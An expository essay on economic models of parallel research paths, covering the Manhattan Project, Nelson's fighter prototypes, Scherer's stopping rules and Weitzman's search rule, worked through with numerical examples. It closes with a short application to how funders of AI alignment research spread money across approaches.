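# Parallel research paths and the diversity of research portfolios: the economic models and what they imply for AI alignment

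## The problem of several possible approaches and one budget

Parallel research means funding several technical approaches to one problem at the same time, because nobody knows which will work. Economists have modelled it since the 1950s. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, judged that it suited the US Air Force best when the technical advance was large, the best route was uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system. Funders of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, now also have to choose whether to fund several approaches at once.

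The clearest example of this decision is the American atomic bomb programme. In May 1942 James Conant, one of its leaders, wrote to his chief, Vannevar Bush, that five methods of making bomb material were about equally likely to succeed. Three would separate uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs, by centrifuge, diffusion or electromagnets. The other two would make plutonium in a reactor containing either graphite or heavy water. Taking all five to production meant committing 500 million dollars, according to the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. Conant presumed that some methods would prove faster than others, but it was too early to say which. Dropping any one might cause a serious delay, and Germany was possibly ahead.

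Bush asked a new committee to budget each method for the next eighteen months and advise how many to continue. *The Manhattan Project* recounts that on 23 May the programme's leaders, unable to identify a front-runner, recommended pursuing every method as fast as possible. General Leslie Groves, who took over that September, soon dropped the centrifuge method.

A funder therefore has to decide which approaches to fund, how many, and in what order. These decisions also come up outside wartime. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) mentions the story that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials for his lamp filament. It also mentions that DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five of them into further experiments.

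### When only the best result counts

It is natural to call a set of research projects a portfolio and to reach for the theory of financial portfolios. That theory fits badly, and the reason is the payoff. An investor who holds two shares collects the return on both. Someone who funds two ways of making the same product will normally use only the better one. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, build their whole analysis on this. If the two projects produce results worth x₁ and x₂, the benefit to society is max{x₁, x₂}, the larger of the two, where the investor would have x₁ + x₂. Making the same discovery a second time adds nothing. (They set aside independent confirmation of a finding, which does have value.)

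Suppose an approach works if a fair coin lands heads. It is worth 100 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Its success probability is ½, and its expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. Suppose there is also a safe kind of approach that is always worth exactly 50.

If the funder has money for only one project, the two kinds have the same expected value, but with money for two, the coins are the better choice. Two safe projects give a best result of 50, so the second adds nothing. Two coins give at least one head three times in four, so the expected value of the better result is ¾ × 100 = 75. Each coin still has an expected value of 50, and the gain comes from being able to ignore a tail whenever the other coin shows a head.

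A wider spread of outcomes raises the expected payoff further. Suppose each project is worth 200 with probability ¼ and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is still 50. The chance that at least one of two succeeds is now 7/16, and the better result has an expected value of 87.5. Both projects fail more than half the time, but the funder is still better off on average.

An investor judges the same projects differently. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), the paper behind modern portfolio theory, proposed that investors should want a high expected return and a low variance. Variance, a measure of spread, is the average squared distance of the outcomes from their expected value. A single coin has a variance of 2,500 and the safe project has none, so a Markowitz investor takes the safe project.

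The figure of 75 above also assumed that the coins were independent, meaning that learning how one turned out does not change the odds for the other. Research approaches are often not independent, because they rest on the same piece of physics or come from the same school of thought. Two approaches are positively correlated when they tend to succeed or fail together, and negatively correlated when one tends to succeed where the other fails. Here are the two coins again, first for an investor who puts half his money on each, then for a funder who uses only the better result.

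| How the coins land | Investor: expected value | Investor: variance | Funder: expected value of the better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same way | 50 | 2,500 | 50 |
| Independently | 50 | 1,250 | 75 |
| Always opposite ways | 50 | 0 | 100 |

Correlation between an investor's shares affects the portfolio's risk but not its expected return, whereas correlation between a funder's research approaches affects the expected value itself. Markowitz pointed out that an investor who cared only about expected return would never have a reason to diversify, since a mixture of shares cannot have a higher expected return than the best share in it. To explain why people diversify, he had to assume that they dislike variance. A research funder who is indifferent to risk still has a reason to back two approaches instead of one, provided that they are not too alike and the second does not cost too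 much.

Dasgupta and Maskin note that basic research sometimes comes close to the case in the bottom row of the table. There may be only one right way to attack a problem, and nobody knows in advance which it is, so if one of two approaches is right, the other must be wrong.

### How far the two kinds of portfolio can part

Low correlation between projects benefits both investors and research funders, but the investor's method may not suit the funder without changes. We can test whether it does with figures from *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (Buzzacchi, 2022). Three projects, A, B and C, share one mission. A and B use very similar methods, while C uses a different one. Experts expect returns of 1.00 from A, 0.95 from B and 0.70 from C, with standard deviations of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.22. The correlation is 0.9 between A and B, 0.3 between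 A and C, and zero between B and C.

Buzzacchi first treats these as financial assets, with bell-shaped returns that the agency averages. A risk-averse agency then likes B with C best and A with B least, because C's independence cancels so much of the risk. If only the better result counts and everything else stays the same, its expected value is about 1.03 for A with B, 1.03 for A with C, and 0.99 for B with C. The pair that the risk-averse agency liked best is now the worst of the three, and slightly worse than project A alone.

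C is still useful, though its expected return is far below B's. It adds almost as much to A as B does, because B mostly succeeds when A has already succeeded. A funder misses this by scoring proposals one at a time and funding them from the top of the list down.

The spread of possible payoffs can also affect the order in which approaches should be tried. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a firm that wants a cheaper way to make a commodity and will use only one of two technologies, alpha or omega. Research on alpha costs 15, takes one period, and leads to savings of 100 or 55 with equal probability. Research on omega costs 20, takes two periods, and leads to savings of 240 with probability 0.2 and to none otherwise. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, the expected net present value is 55.5 for researching alpha alone and 19.7 for omega alone.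 Alpha is cheaper, quicker and less risky to research, and its average savings are higher.

But the firm should research omega first. The best plan that starts with omega is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for the best plan that starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the firm stops without paying for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. How early a project should be researched depends on its chance of a result good enough to end the search, and very little on how badly it does the rest of the time.

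The margin in this example is under one per cent, which is too small to base a major funding decision on. Weitzman also assumes that projects are independent, are researched one at a time, and cannot be abandoned halfway. Still, the ordering is the reverse of what most people would guess from the two projects' expected values.

All of this assumes that only the best result counts, which is an idealisation. Scherer observes that several successes can each be valuable when buyers have different tastes. The bomb programme didn't fit the assumption either, because gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation together produced the material for the Hiroshima bomb, so their contributions added up. But in May 1942 nobody had a working production method, so a first success was worth far more than a second. When that is true, the larger of the two results approximates the benefit much better than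 their sum does.

### Who does the choosing

So far we have assumed that one person controls the whole budget. Economists call this imagined person the planner, who assigns all the researchers to maximize the total expected benefit. No real field has a planner, but the idea provides a benchmark to compare with what researchers do when they choose for themselves.

Researchers' incentives differ from the planner's because of how researchers are rewarded. Under a winner-takes-all reward, everything goes to whoever succeeds first or best. Patents work roughly like this, and so does scientific credit, which goes to whoever makes a discovery first. Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the difference with two teams, each of which may succeed or fail. Leaving costs aside, the planner does not mind whether both teams succeed or only one does, since the problem is solved either way. But the first team would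 rather succeed alone than share the success, and would much rather succeed alone than see its rival do so.

They quote the biologist Peter Medawar, who wrote that if James Watson and Francis Crick had not found the structure of DNA, someone else would have, almost certainly Linus Pauling and almost certainly very soon. On that view, Watson and Crick would have lost nearly everything they were competing for, even though the discovery would have come only a little later.

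Real rewards are less extreme than this. As Dasgupta and Maskin say, the runner-up usually earns something, though far less than in proportion to the quality of the work. But rewarding the runner-up a little does not by itself close the gap between researchers' preferences and the planner's, and that gap is a reason to suspect that researchers left to themselves will not choose the planner's mix.

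### One problem or many

Discussions of research diversity mix up two questions that Dasgupta and Maskin list separately. The first is about research lines, the problems or technologies that researchers can choose to work on, and asks which problems should be on the agenda. The second is about approaches, the technical ways of attacking a given problem, and asks how many projects, of what kinds, should tackle each one. Advice to diversify could apply to either question, and the calculations give different results for each.

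In the coin example, two independent coins on one problem worth 100 give an expected benefit of 75, so the second coin adds 25. If the second coin goes on a different problem, also worth 100, it adds 50, because solving both problems is worth 200. The second coin should go on the first problem only if that problem is worth more than twice as much as the other.

With one coin on each problem, correlation also no longer affects the expected total, which is 100 whether the coins land the same way, independently or opposite ways. It affects only the risk, so diversification is valuable only to a funder who dislikes variance, as in Markowitz's model. Buzzacchi doubts that a public granting agency has to be risk-averse in the way an investor is, because it pays for public goods.

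The same project can count as an approach or as a research line, depending on which problem the funder has in mind, so it helps to name the problem before counting the projects. In 1942, for example, gaseous diffusion was one approach to making uranium-235. It needed a corrosion-resistant barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch, and making that barrier was itself a problem with rival approaches.

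### The same decision in AI alignment

AI alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems reliably act as people intend and avoid harmful behaviour. Its funders do not know which methods will work on systems more capable than today's, and they have spread their money in very different ways. The Alignment Project, a fund led by Britain's AI Security Institute, had over £27 million for about 60 projects in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the same announcement, an OpenAI research executive called for independent teams to test "different assumptions and approaches". That year, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes this as its largest AI safety grant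 ever. A single grant can still support several approaches, because Resolution can pursue more than one itself and, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, has a small budget to fund other groups.

The coin example assumes that the funder can see how the coins landed, an assumption that is weaker in alignment. Weitzman's firm knows what each technology will save once it finishes its research. An alignment method, however, may look sound on current models and fail on later ones. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives this danger as a reason for setting up the fund. If a funder with two independent coins can't see how they landed, it has to pick one blindly, and the expected value falls from 75 back to 50. A second approach therefore adds no expected value unless somebody can test which approach has worked.

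## Deciding how many approaches to fund at once

If someone can test each approach and recognise a success, the funder then has to decide how many approaches to fund at once. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives a simple rule for choosing that number, under strong assumptions. Every approach has the same probability of success, cost and duration. The approaches succeed or fail independently, and one success solves the problem, so a second adds nothing.

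### When one more approach is worth its cost

Call the probability of success p. A single approach fails with probability 1 − p, and N independent approaches all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

An extra approach makes a difference only if it works and all the others fail. The marginal contribution of the Nth approach, meaning what it adds to the chance that the problem is solved, is thus p(1 − p)^(N−1). If a solution is worth B and each approach costs M, the funder should pay for the Nth approach as long as

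p(1 − p)^(N−1) × B > M.

The left side shrinks with every approach, so the funder can stop at the first one that doesn't pay.

Suppose success is worth 100 and each approach costs 2. If each approach has an independent 50% chance of success, the first adds 50 to the expected benefit, the second 25, the third 12.5, the fourth 6.3 and the fifth 3.1. A sixth would add only 1.6, which is less than it costs, so the best number is five. Here is the same calculation for lower chances of success.

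| Chance that one approach works | What the first approach adds | Best number of approaches | Chance that at least one works | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 97% | 86.9 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 11 | 91% | 69.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 16 | 81% | 49.5 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 18 | 60% | 24.3 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 14 | 35% | 6.7 |

The best number of approaches to fund rises and then falls as the odds of success drop. This is because lower odds make it more likely that the earlier approaches all fail and another is needed, but also make the next one less likely to succeed. The first effect is stronger until the odds fall to about 0.05, and the second is stronger below that. At 0.02 the first approach adds exactly as much value as it costs, and below that the funder should fund none.

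Ding and Eliashberg (2002) proved in *Structuring the New Product Development Pipeline* that the best number of approaches to fund always peaks at some p between 0 and 1. Lower odds of success therefore don't always call for more approaches, although people often claim they do. Scherer (2011) makes the claim without qualification in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. In our example the peak comes at a p of about 0.053, and no value of p would justify a nineteenth approach. The Nth approach adds most when p is 1/N, and even then a nineteenth adds only 1.99, which is less than it costs. A second approach adds p(1 − p) of the benefit, which is never more than a quarter. So if one approach costs more than a quarter of the benefit, the choice is between funding one and funding none.

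Scherer's calculations suggest why the peak is easy to miss. He set the cost of an approach at 1,000 dollars, let the benefits run until year 25, and discounted them at 6 per cent a year. With p at 0.01 and benefits of 25,000 dollars a year, worth about 296,000 dollars today, the best plan that runs everything at once has 108 approaches, and the stopping rule gives the same number. For benefits that large, the peak comes at a p of about 0.009. The lowest value Scherer tried was 0.01, so a lower p meant more approaches across all the values he tried. But at benefits of 10,000 dollars a year, where research with p at 0.01 barely pays, the rule gives 35 approaches at 0.05 and only 17 at 0.01.

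The claim is right for a hard problem with an enormous payoff, which may be the case most people have in mind. It can be badly wrong for a hard problem with a moderate payoff, where the funder should first check whether even one approach is worth its cost.

The number of approaches doesn't have to be very precise if the estimate of p is right. At p = 0.05, funding 12 approaches instead of 18 lowers the expected net benefit from 24.3 to 22.0, and funding 25 lowers it to 22.3. A mistake about p does more damage. If p is actually 0.015, the 18 approaches still cost 36 but bring an expected benefit of only 24, and the funder would have done better to fund none.

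### How the benefit changes the number

A larger benefit always justifies at least as many approaches, but the number grows slowly. Each extra approach multiplies the chance that all of them fail by 1 − p, so for a given p, making the benefit ten times larger always adds roughly the same number of approaches. At p = 0.5, raising the benefit from 100 to 1,000 raises the best number from 5 to 8. At p = 0.03, it raises it from 14 to 89. The value of a solution therefore affects how many approaches to fund most when each one is unlikely to succeed.

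Ding and Eliashberg applied a more elaborate version of the rule to HIV vaccines. A candidate vaccine had to pass three phases of clinical trials, and the developer could drop the failures after each phase. Ding and Eliashberg put the value of a successful vaccine at $130 million in profit for one firm and $113.5 billion for public policy makers, who would count the savings on treating AIDS. On these figures, the firm should start with five candidates and the policy maker with 34. In practice, firms rarely pursued more than three.

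The public benefit is almost 900 times the private one, but the best number of candidates to fund is only about seven times as large. A candidate's chance of passing all three phases was about 23 per cent. At those odds, our simpler rule adds about 26 candidates when the benefit is 900 times as large, close to the 29 that the full model adds.

They also calculated that if a candidate's chance of passing the last phase were 0.3 instead of 0.63, the policy maker should start with 65 candidates instead of 34, while the firm should start with four instead of five. The lower chance has opposite effects because the benefit is much smaller for the firm.

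I would not lean on the vaccine figures themselves.

In Ding and Eliashberg's model, 34 candidates would give a 99.97 per cent chance of at least one vaccine. That figure depends on using average industry success rates for drugs in general and on treating the candidates as independent. If all the candidates relied on the same mistaken idea about immunity, they would fail together.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

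In the models so far, each approach either solves the problem or leaves the funder with nothing. Nelson considered a case in which the buyer will get its product anyway, and early work reveals which design is cheapest to finish. Scherer retells Nelson's example, using the version published in 1961.

The Air Force wants a new fighter and cannot tell which of several designs is best. Building and flying a prototype of any design costs $10 million and takes 20 months. With probability 0.4, the tests show that the design is good, and finishing it costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. After the tests, the Air Force finishes only one design, choosing a good one if it has one.

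Hakansson (1967), in *An Adaptive Method of Test Selection in System Development*, wrote the expected cost of Nelson's strategies as a general formula. With N prototypes, the chance that every design is poor is 0.6^N, so in this example the expected cost in millions of dollars is

10N + 50(1 − 0.6^N) + 100 × 0.6^N.

By the same reasoning, the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6^N months. The last column of the table adds 1 million dollars for every month, which is what Nelson assumed delay would cost.

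| Prototypes | Expected cost (millions of dollars) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one. The second costs 10 million, but it cuts the chance of having only a poor design from 0.6 to 0.36. Since a poor design costs 50 million more to finish, this saves 12 million on average. A third prototype saves only another 7.2 million on average, so the savings alone don't justify building it.

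If each month of delay costs 1 million dollars, a poor design is 80 million worse than a good one, including 30 million for the extra 30 months it takes. The third prototype then saves 11.5 million, which is more than it costs, and the fourth saves 6.9 million, which is less, so three is best. This applies the same stopping rule, with p at 0.4 and the gap between a good and a poor design in place of the benefit. Three is still best if a month of delay costs anywhere between about 0.65 and 2.2 million dollars.

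The result depends much more on the price of a prototype. If a prototype cost 20 million dollars, a second one would cost more than the 19.2 million it saves, so the Air Force should build only one. Nelson compared only prototypes built at the same time, although building them one after another costs less but takes longer.

Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, thought that early testing was often cheap and informative. He drew on about fifty case studies of military projects, written by researchers at RAND, where Nelson had developed his model. For a jet engine, testing a preliminary model might cost $5 million to $15 million, and it predicted the engine's final performance much better than a design study could. Serious problems could still appear after the developer had spent $150 million, but it was usually fairly clear which engines would be good once a third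 to a half of the money had been spent.

In a comment printed with Klein's paper, Scherer agreed only in part. He interpreted data from a Harvard project on weapons as showing that doubts about technical feasibility fell sharply early on, while predictions of development time and cost improved more gradually, and doubts about reliability and operating cost lasted until late. This fits poorly with Nelson's example, in which the prototype reveals exactly how much time and money a design still needs. Each extra prototype is worth less if testing it reveals less.

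Scherer also pointed out drawbacks that the price of a prototype doesn't include. The best engineers are scarce, and a second or third design takes some of them away from the first. Managers can have more alternatives than they can evaluate, and he had seen decision making break down for this reason. In Nelson's example, three prototypes beat two by only 1.5 million dollars, so two would be the best number if these problems made the third prototype's losses greater than that.

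### What a month of delay costs

Nelson concluded that when time is important, a funder should run more projects in parallel and also spend faster on each. But his figure of 1 million dollars a month was simply an assumption. Scherer's correction was to work out the cost of delay from the value of the product. Finishing a project starts a stream of benefits, and what the funder loses by finishing a month late is the benefits of that month. The funder should therefore choose the completion time T that maximises

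∫ v(t)e^(−rt) dt − C(T), with the integral running from T to H.

Here v(t) is the benefit per unit of time at time t, r is the discount rate, H is the last date the funder cares about, and C(T) is the cost of finishing by time T. The funder gains by spending more to finish sooner until saving one more month costs as much as a month's use of the product is worth today.

In the fighter example, leaving out interest, the Air Force should build two prototypes if the finished aircraft is worth $500,000 a month and four if it is worth $3 million a month. Scherer calls this monthly value the depth of the benefit stream. The deeper the stream, the more approaches a funder should run at the same time.

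The formula fixes the end date H, so a fighter that arrives a year late has a year less of useful life. This assumption makes sense if enemy aircraft will make the fighter obsolete by a certain date. But if a late fighter would stay useful for just as long, the funder loses only the interest on the benefits, and the case for hurrying is much weaker.

Larger yearly benefits also raise the number of approaches through the original stopping rule, because they make a solution worth more. The effect is largest when each approach is unlikely to succeed. With Scherer's costs and interest rate, and every approach running in the first year, doubling the benefits from 25,000 to 50,000 dollars a year raises the best number of approaches from 108 to 177 at p = 0.01, but only from 19 to 22 at p = 0.2.

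### When successes differ in value

Research results usually vary in value rather than simply succeeding or failing. Suppose the funder tries several approaches and uses the best result. To decide when to stop adding approaches, the funder then has to compare the cost of another one with how much it is likely to improve on the best result so far.

The number of approaches worth funding also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. For example, an approach's value might follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50. Small values are common, there is no upper limit, and the chance of exceeding a given value halves with every 35 points. This distribution has the same mean and variance as a coin worth 100 or nothing. As with the coin, the first approach adds 50 and the second adds 25. But the Nth adds 50/N, which falls much more slowly than the coin's contribution. At a cost of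 2 per approach, the funder should back 24 approaches, compared with five for coins. More approaches are worth funding because a better result can still beat a very good exponential one, whereas further coins add nothing once one has landed heads and reached the maximum of 100.

The evidence suggests that real payoffs have an even longer tail. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) found that the top tenth of each sample accounted for between 48 and 93 per cent of total returns.

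To see how many approaches are worth funding with such payoffs, Scherer compared research to throwing darts, without being able to aim, at a board with 100 cells. He drew each cell's payoff from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the payoff follows a bell curve. Half the cells pay less than about 1,000 dollars, one in six pays more than 10,000, and one in 44 pays more than 100,000. Hitting a cell twice adds nothing, but payoffs from different cells add up, as when several products suit different buyers. Scherer ran the experiment on 40 boards, with up to 100 throws at each and a cost of zero to 12,000 dollars per throw.

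The best cell paid $1,065,124 on the luckiest board and $58,010 on the unluckiest. When a throw cost $4,000 or less, the average net payoff was highest at 100 throws, the most Scherer tried. At $6,000 there were two peaks, one of $120,650 at 20 throws and a higher one of $149,829 at 50. Someone with perfect aim would have stopped after 22. At $8,000, 20 throws averaged $80,650 and 40 averaged $62,979. In an earlier run of the same experiment, the peaks had appeared at 25 throws. Scherer was confident only that the best number lies between 15 and 40 when costs are so high that the average project barely breaks even.

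Scherer attributed the odd peak at 20 throws to luck, and a short calculation supports this. On average, a throw adds the mean payoff of a cell, about 14,200 dollars, multiplied by the chance that no earlier dart has hit the same cell. That chance falls by 1 per cent with every throw, so the average net payoff rises smoothly to a single peak and then declines. The peak is at about 86 throws when a throw costs 6,000 dollars and 57 when it costs 8,000, well above the numbers in the experiment. It is at 35 throws when a throw costs 10,000 dollars and 17 when it costs 12,000, which fits Scherer's range. Forty boards were too few to locate the peaks, because a handful of huge payoffs dominated the averages.

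Scherer and Harhoff concluded that payoffs are so skewed that the total return varies substantially even across a large number of projects. They therefore argued against judging a technology programme harshly for its many failures, since a few big successes may supply most of its value. Because returns vary this much and a funder sees the result of only one portfolio, a poor overall result is weak evidence that the funder backed the wrong number of approaches.

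## Choosing between parallel and sequential work, and when to stop a project

In Nelson's fighter example, the Air Force orders all its prototypes at the start, so it cannot use the test results from one to decide whether to build another. Scherer reworked the example so that the Air Force builds and tests one prototype at a time. If a design is good, the Air Force finishes it. If the design is poor, the Air Force builds a prototype of a different one, up to a limit set in advance. If the last design is also poor, the Air Force finishes a poor one anyway.

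With a limit of three, the Air Force builds a second prototype with probability 0.6 and a third with probability 0.36. All three designs are poor with probability 0.216. The expected cost in millions of dollars is therefore

10 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) + 50 × 0.784 + 100 × 0.216 = 80.4.

The same probabilities give an expected time of 65.7 months. This plan is cheaper but slower than all of Nelson's parallel plans.

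| Plan | Expected cost (millions of dollars) | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Three prototypes at once | 90.8 | 46.5 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 |
| Up to two, one at a time | 84.0 | 62.8 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 |
| Up to four, one at a time | 78.2 | 67.4 |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 |

When sequential plans are included, Nelson's figures show what Scherer calls a time-cost tradeoff: finishing sooner on average costs more on average. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, however, told Scherer in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. Nelson's figures seem to give him some support if the sequential plans are left out, since two prototypes at once were both cheaper and faster than one.

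Sequential work saves money because, as Scherer argued in 1966, putting off a cost lowers its expected value whenever something might make it unnecessary in the meantime. The savings shrink with each additional prototype because the Air Force is less and less likely to need it. Allowing a second prototype in sequence saves 6 million dollars on average, a third 3.6 million and a fourth 2.2 million.

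Whether the saving is worth the wait depends on the cost of delay. Three prototypes in sequence beat two at once only if a month of delay costs less than about $510,000. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, the sequential plan costs $146.1 million including delay, and the best parallel plan costs $137.3 million.

The plan in the last row of the table, which neither Nelson nor Scherer considered, does better than both. Building two prototypes and then two more if necessary takes about as long as building just two and costs 4.3 million dollars less. Its total cost, including delay, is 134.8 million dollars. So the funder should decide how many approaches to run in each round, rather than choose between parallel and sequential work.

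### How many rounds to plan

Scherer studied this question for long shots, such as the early search for drug molecules. Each trial again takes a year and costs 1,000 dollars, and it has a 0.01 chance of success. A success brings in 25,000 dollars a year. The funder runs the same number of trials every year and stops at the first success. For each number of years, Scherer found the most profitable number of trials. The last column below comes from applying his formula to those schedules.

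| Years of trials planned | Trials per year | Trials in total, if all fail | Chance of success | Expected time (years) | Expected net benefit (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 0.662 | 1.00 | 88,000 |
| 2 | 87 | 174 | 0.826 | 1.42 | 118,000 |
| 3 | 74 | 222 | 0.893 | 1.70 | 131,000 |
| 4 | 66 | 264 | 0.930 | 1.92 | 139,000 |

Moving from one year to two gains the funder about 30,000 dollars, roughly three-fifths of the gain from moving from one year to four. The two-year plan allows for up to 174 trials, compared with 108 in the one-year plan, but 58 per cent of the time the first 87 produce a success and the funder doesn't pay for the rest. On average the funder pays for about 123 trials, only 15 more than in the one-year plan, and the chance of success rises by 16 percentage points.

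Later rounds add less because the funder probably won't reach them. The funder reaches the third year of the three-year plan only 23 per cent of the time, and the fourth year of the four-year plan only 14 per cent of the time. Any success in those years also comes later and brings benefits for fewer years.

For the same reason, a funder doesn't need to know exactly how many rounds there will be. In his 1966 simulations, Scherer found that profits hardly changed when he stretched or shortened the schedule while keeping the right number of trials per year, but that getting the number per year wrong was costly. He advised doing the best one can this year and redoing the plan next year with whatever has been learned.

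Running the same number of trials in each period isn't always cheapest. Suppose a funder wants a 95 per cent chance of success within six periods, and each trial succeeds with probability 0.05. That takes 60 trials. The cheapest schedule runs 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 trials, leaving most of them until later because an early success makes the rest unnecessary. On average, the funder pays for 23 trials. This is only 3.3 per cent cheaper than running ten per period, and it takes about 2.9 periods on average instead of 2.4. The schedule suits a funder who has to meet a final date but gains nothing by finishing early, which must be fairly rare.

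### Which approach to try first

So far all the approaches have been alike, so their order didn't matter. When they differ, Weitzman has a rule for searching one at a time, which applies when the approaches are independent and only the best result counts. The rule gives each project a single number, its reservation value. Imagine that the funder already has a result worth z. Trying another project is worthwhile if the expected improvement on z is greater than the cost. The reservation value is the z at which the two are equal. Leaving out interest, it solves

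c = E[max(x − z, 0)],

where c is the project's cost, x is its uncertain result and E means the expected value.

The funder then tries projects from highest reservation value to lowest, and stops when the best result so far is worth more than the reservation value of every project left.

For a project that costs c and pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, the reservation value is R − c/p. A long shot that costs 2 and pays 100 with probability 0.2 therefore has a reservation value of 100 − 2/0.2 = 90. A funder with an endless supply of such long shots would need five tries on average to get one success, so it would spend 10 to get 100, a net gain of 90.

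Now compare a safe project that costs 20 to develop and always gives a result worth 50. Its reservation value is 30. On its own it is the better project, with a net value of 30 against 18 for the long shot. But the long shot should go first:

- If the funder starts with the long shot and develops the safe project only after a failure, the expected net value is −2 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 42.
- If it starts with the safe project, it will still want to try the long shot, because 90 is more than 50. It pays for both every time, and the expected net value is −22 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 38.

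The funder therefore learns nothing it can use by starting with the safe project. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work that grew out of Weitzman's paper, gives the same intuition for a similar example, in which the next step is the same whatever the safer option turns out to be worth. In Weitzman's own example, the reservation values are 58.0 for the omega technology and 55.8 for alpha, so omega goes first.

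If all the projects would produce the same thing, R is the same for each, and the rule becomes to start with the project that has the highest chance of success per dollar. A long shot then goes first only if its cost is low enough. When the prizes differ, it can also go first because its prize is bigger.

The rule also assumes that the funder must complete a project before using it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studied a searcher who can adopt an option without inspecting it, and showed that both the order of search and the stopping point may then change. If the 20 in the example paid for a test rather than development, the funder would have no reason to spend it, since the project is already known to be worth 50.

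### Deadlines and slow starts

Suppose the funder has time for only one round. It can't wait to see whether the long shot works, so its best plan is to run both projects at once, which is worth 38 instead of 42. If it also has money for only one project, it should choose the safe one, because the value of the long shot came largely from having something to fall back on. Weitzman points out that when the funder may try only some of the projects, his rule can't determine which to pick, only the order in which to try them once the funder has picked.

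Another exception arises when the funder can use one result while looking for a better one. A cheap, modest project may then be worth doing first, even if the funder expects to replace it, because the funder benefits from its result in the meantime.

The time needed to start a new approach is another disadvantage of sequential work. In the fighter example, if assembling a new design team after each poor prototype takes ten months, the three-stage plan takes 75.3 months on average instead of 65.7. A plan that hires all its teams at the start avoids this delay.

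*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) shows how to weigh this kind of delay against the cost of testing. In its model, a designer knows that exactly one of several candidates is the best solution, and testing a candidate shows for certain whether it is the best. Suppose there are 30 equally likely candidates, each test costs 1, and each round of tests causes a delay that costs 10. The designer should then, according to the paper's formula, test 20 candidates first and the other 10 only if necessary, at an expected cost of 36.7. Testing all 30 at once would cost 40. Testing them one at a time would cost about 170 on average, nearly all of it from delay.

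If tests become ten times cheaper, the designer should run all 30 at once. If they become ten times faster instead, so that a round of delay costs only 1, the first batch should fall to about seven. Loch and colleagues note that better testing technology favours parallel work only when it makes tests cheaper, though people often expect any improvement to do so. New methods of making and screening compounds let drug companies go from testing five or ten at a time to hundreds or thousands. Computer simulation of car designs, by contrast, cut the wait for results almost to nothing, which makes a quick series of tests more attractive.

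They also showed that unreliable tests favour larger batches. The advantage of working in sequence is that each result can guide the next step, and a result that may be wrong is a weaker guide.

### When one failure changes the odds for the rest

Under Weitzman's assumptions, failures are no reason to give up. If six independent long shots have failed, the seventh still has a reservation value of 90. This seems implausible for real research, where a run of failures usually makes people doubt the whole idea.

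To allow for that doubt in the example, suppose all the long shots depend on the same idea, which is right with probability 0.5. If it is right, each long shot works with probability 0.4, and if it is wrong, none of them can. The first long shot still has a 0.2 chance of success, but the chance for the next falls to 0.15 after one failure, 0.07 after three, and 0.018 after six. After six failures, another try costs 2 and is worth only 1.8, so the funder should stop. A funder who had started ten at once would have paid for all of them.

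Correlation can also affect which approach should go first. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, the funder should start with a project whose result is highly correlated with the others, because the funder would learn something about all of them. He doubted that this would lead to a simple rule except in elementary cases. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a rule based on reservation values stays optimal for a large class of ways a searcher might learn, so such a rule can still be optimal under at least some kinds of correlation.

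Designers can learn from a failure how to improve the next attempt, as well as learning about the odds of success. If they learned enough from each poor fighter prototype to raise the next one's chance of being good by ten percentage points, the three-stage plan would cost 75 million dollars and take 61.6 months, an improvement on both counts. Teams working at the same time can also learn from each other, which favours parallel work. Scherer suspected that learning from earlier attempts is usually the stronger effect, but admitted there was little evidence.

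*Managing Multiple Research Projects* (Francetich, 2014) studies a case where exactly one of two projects can succeed, so a lack of success in one makes the other more likely to be the right one. The right project produces successes at random times, at a known average rate. If research is cheap enough, or successes come fast enough, a funder who strongly favours one project should start with it alone. If that project produces no success for long enough, the funder should add the second and keep the first, even though switching seems especially reasonable when only one can succeed.

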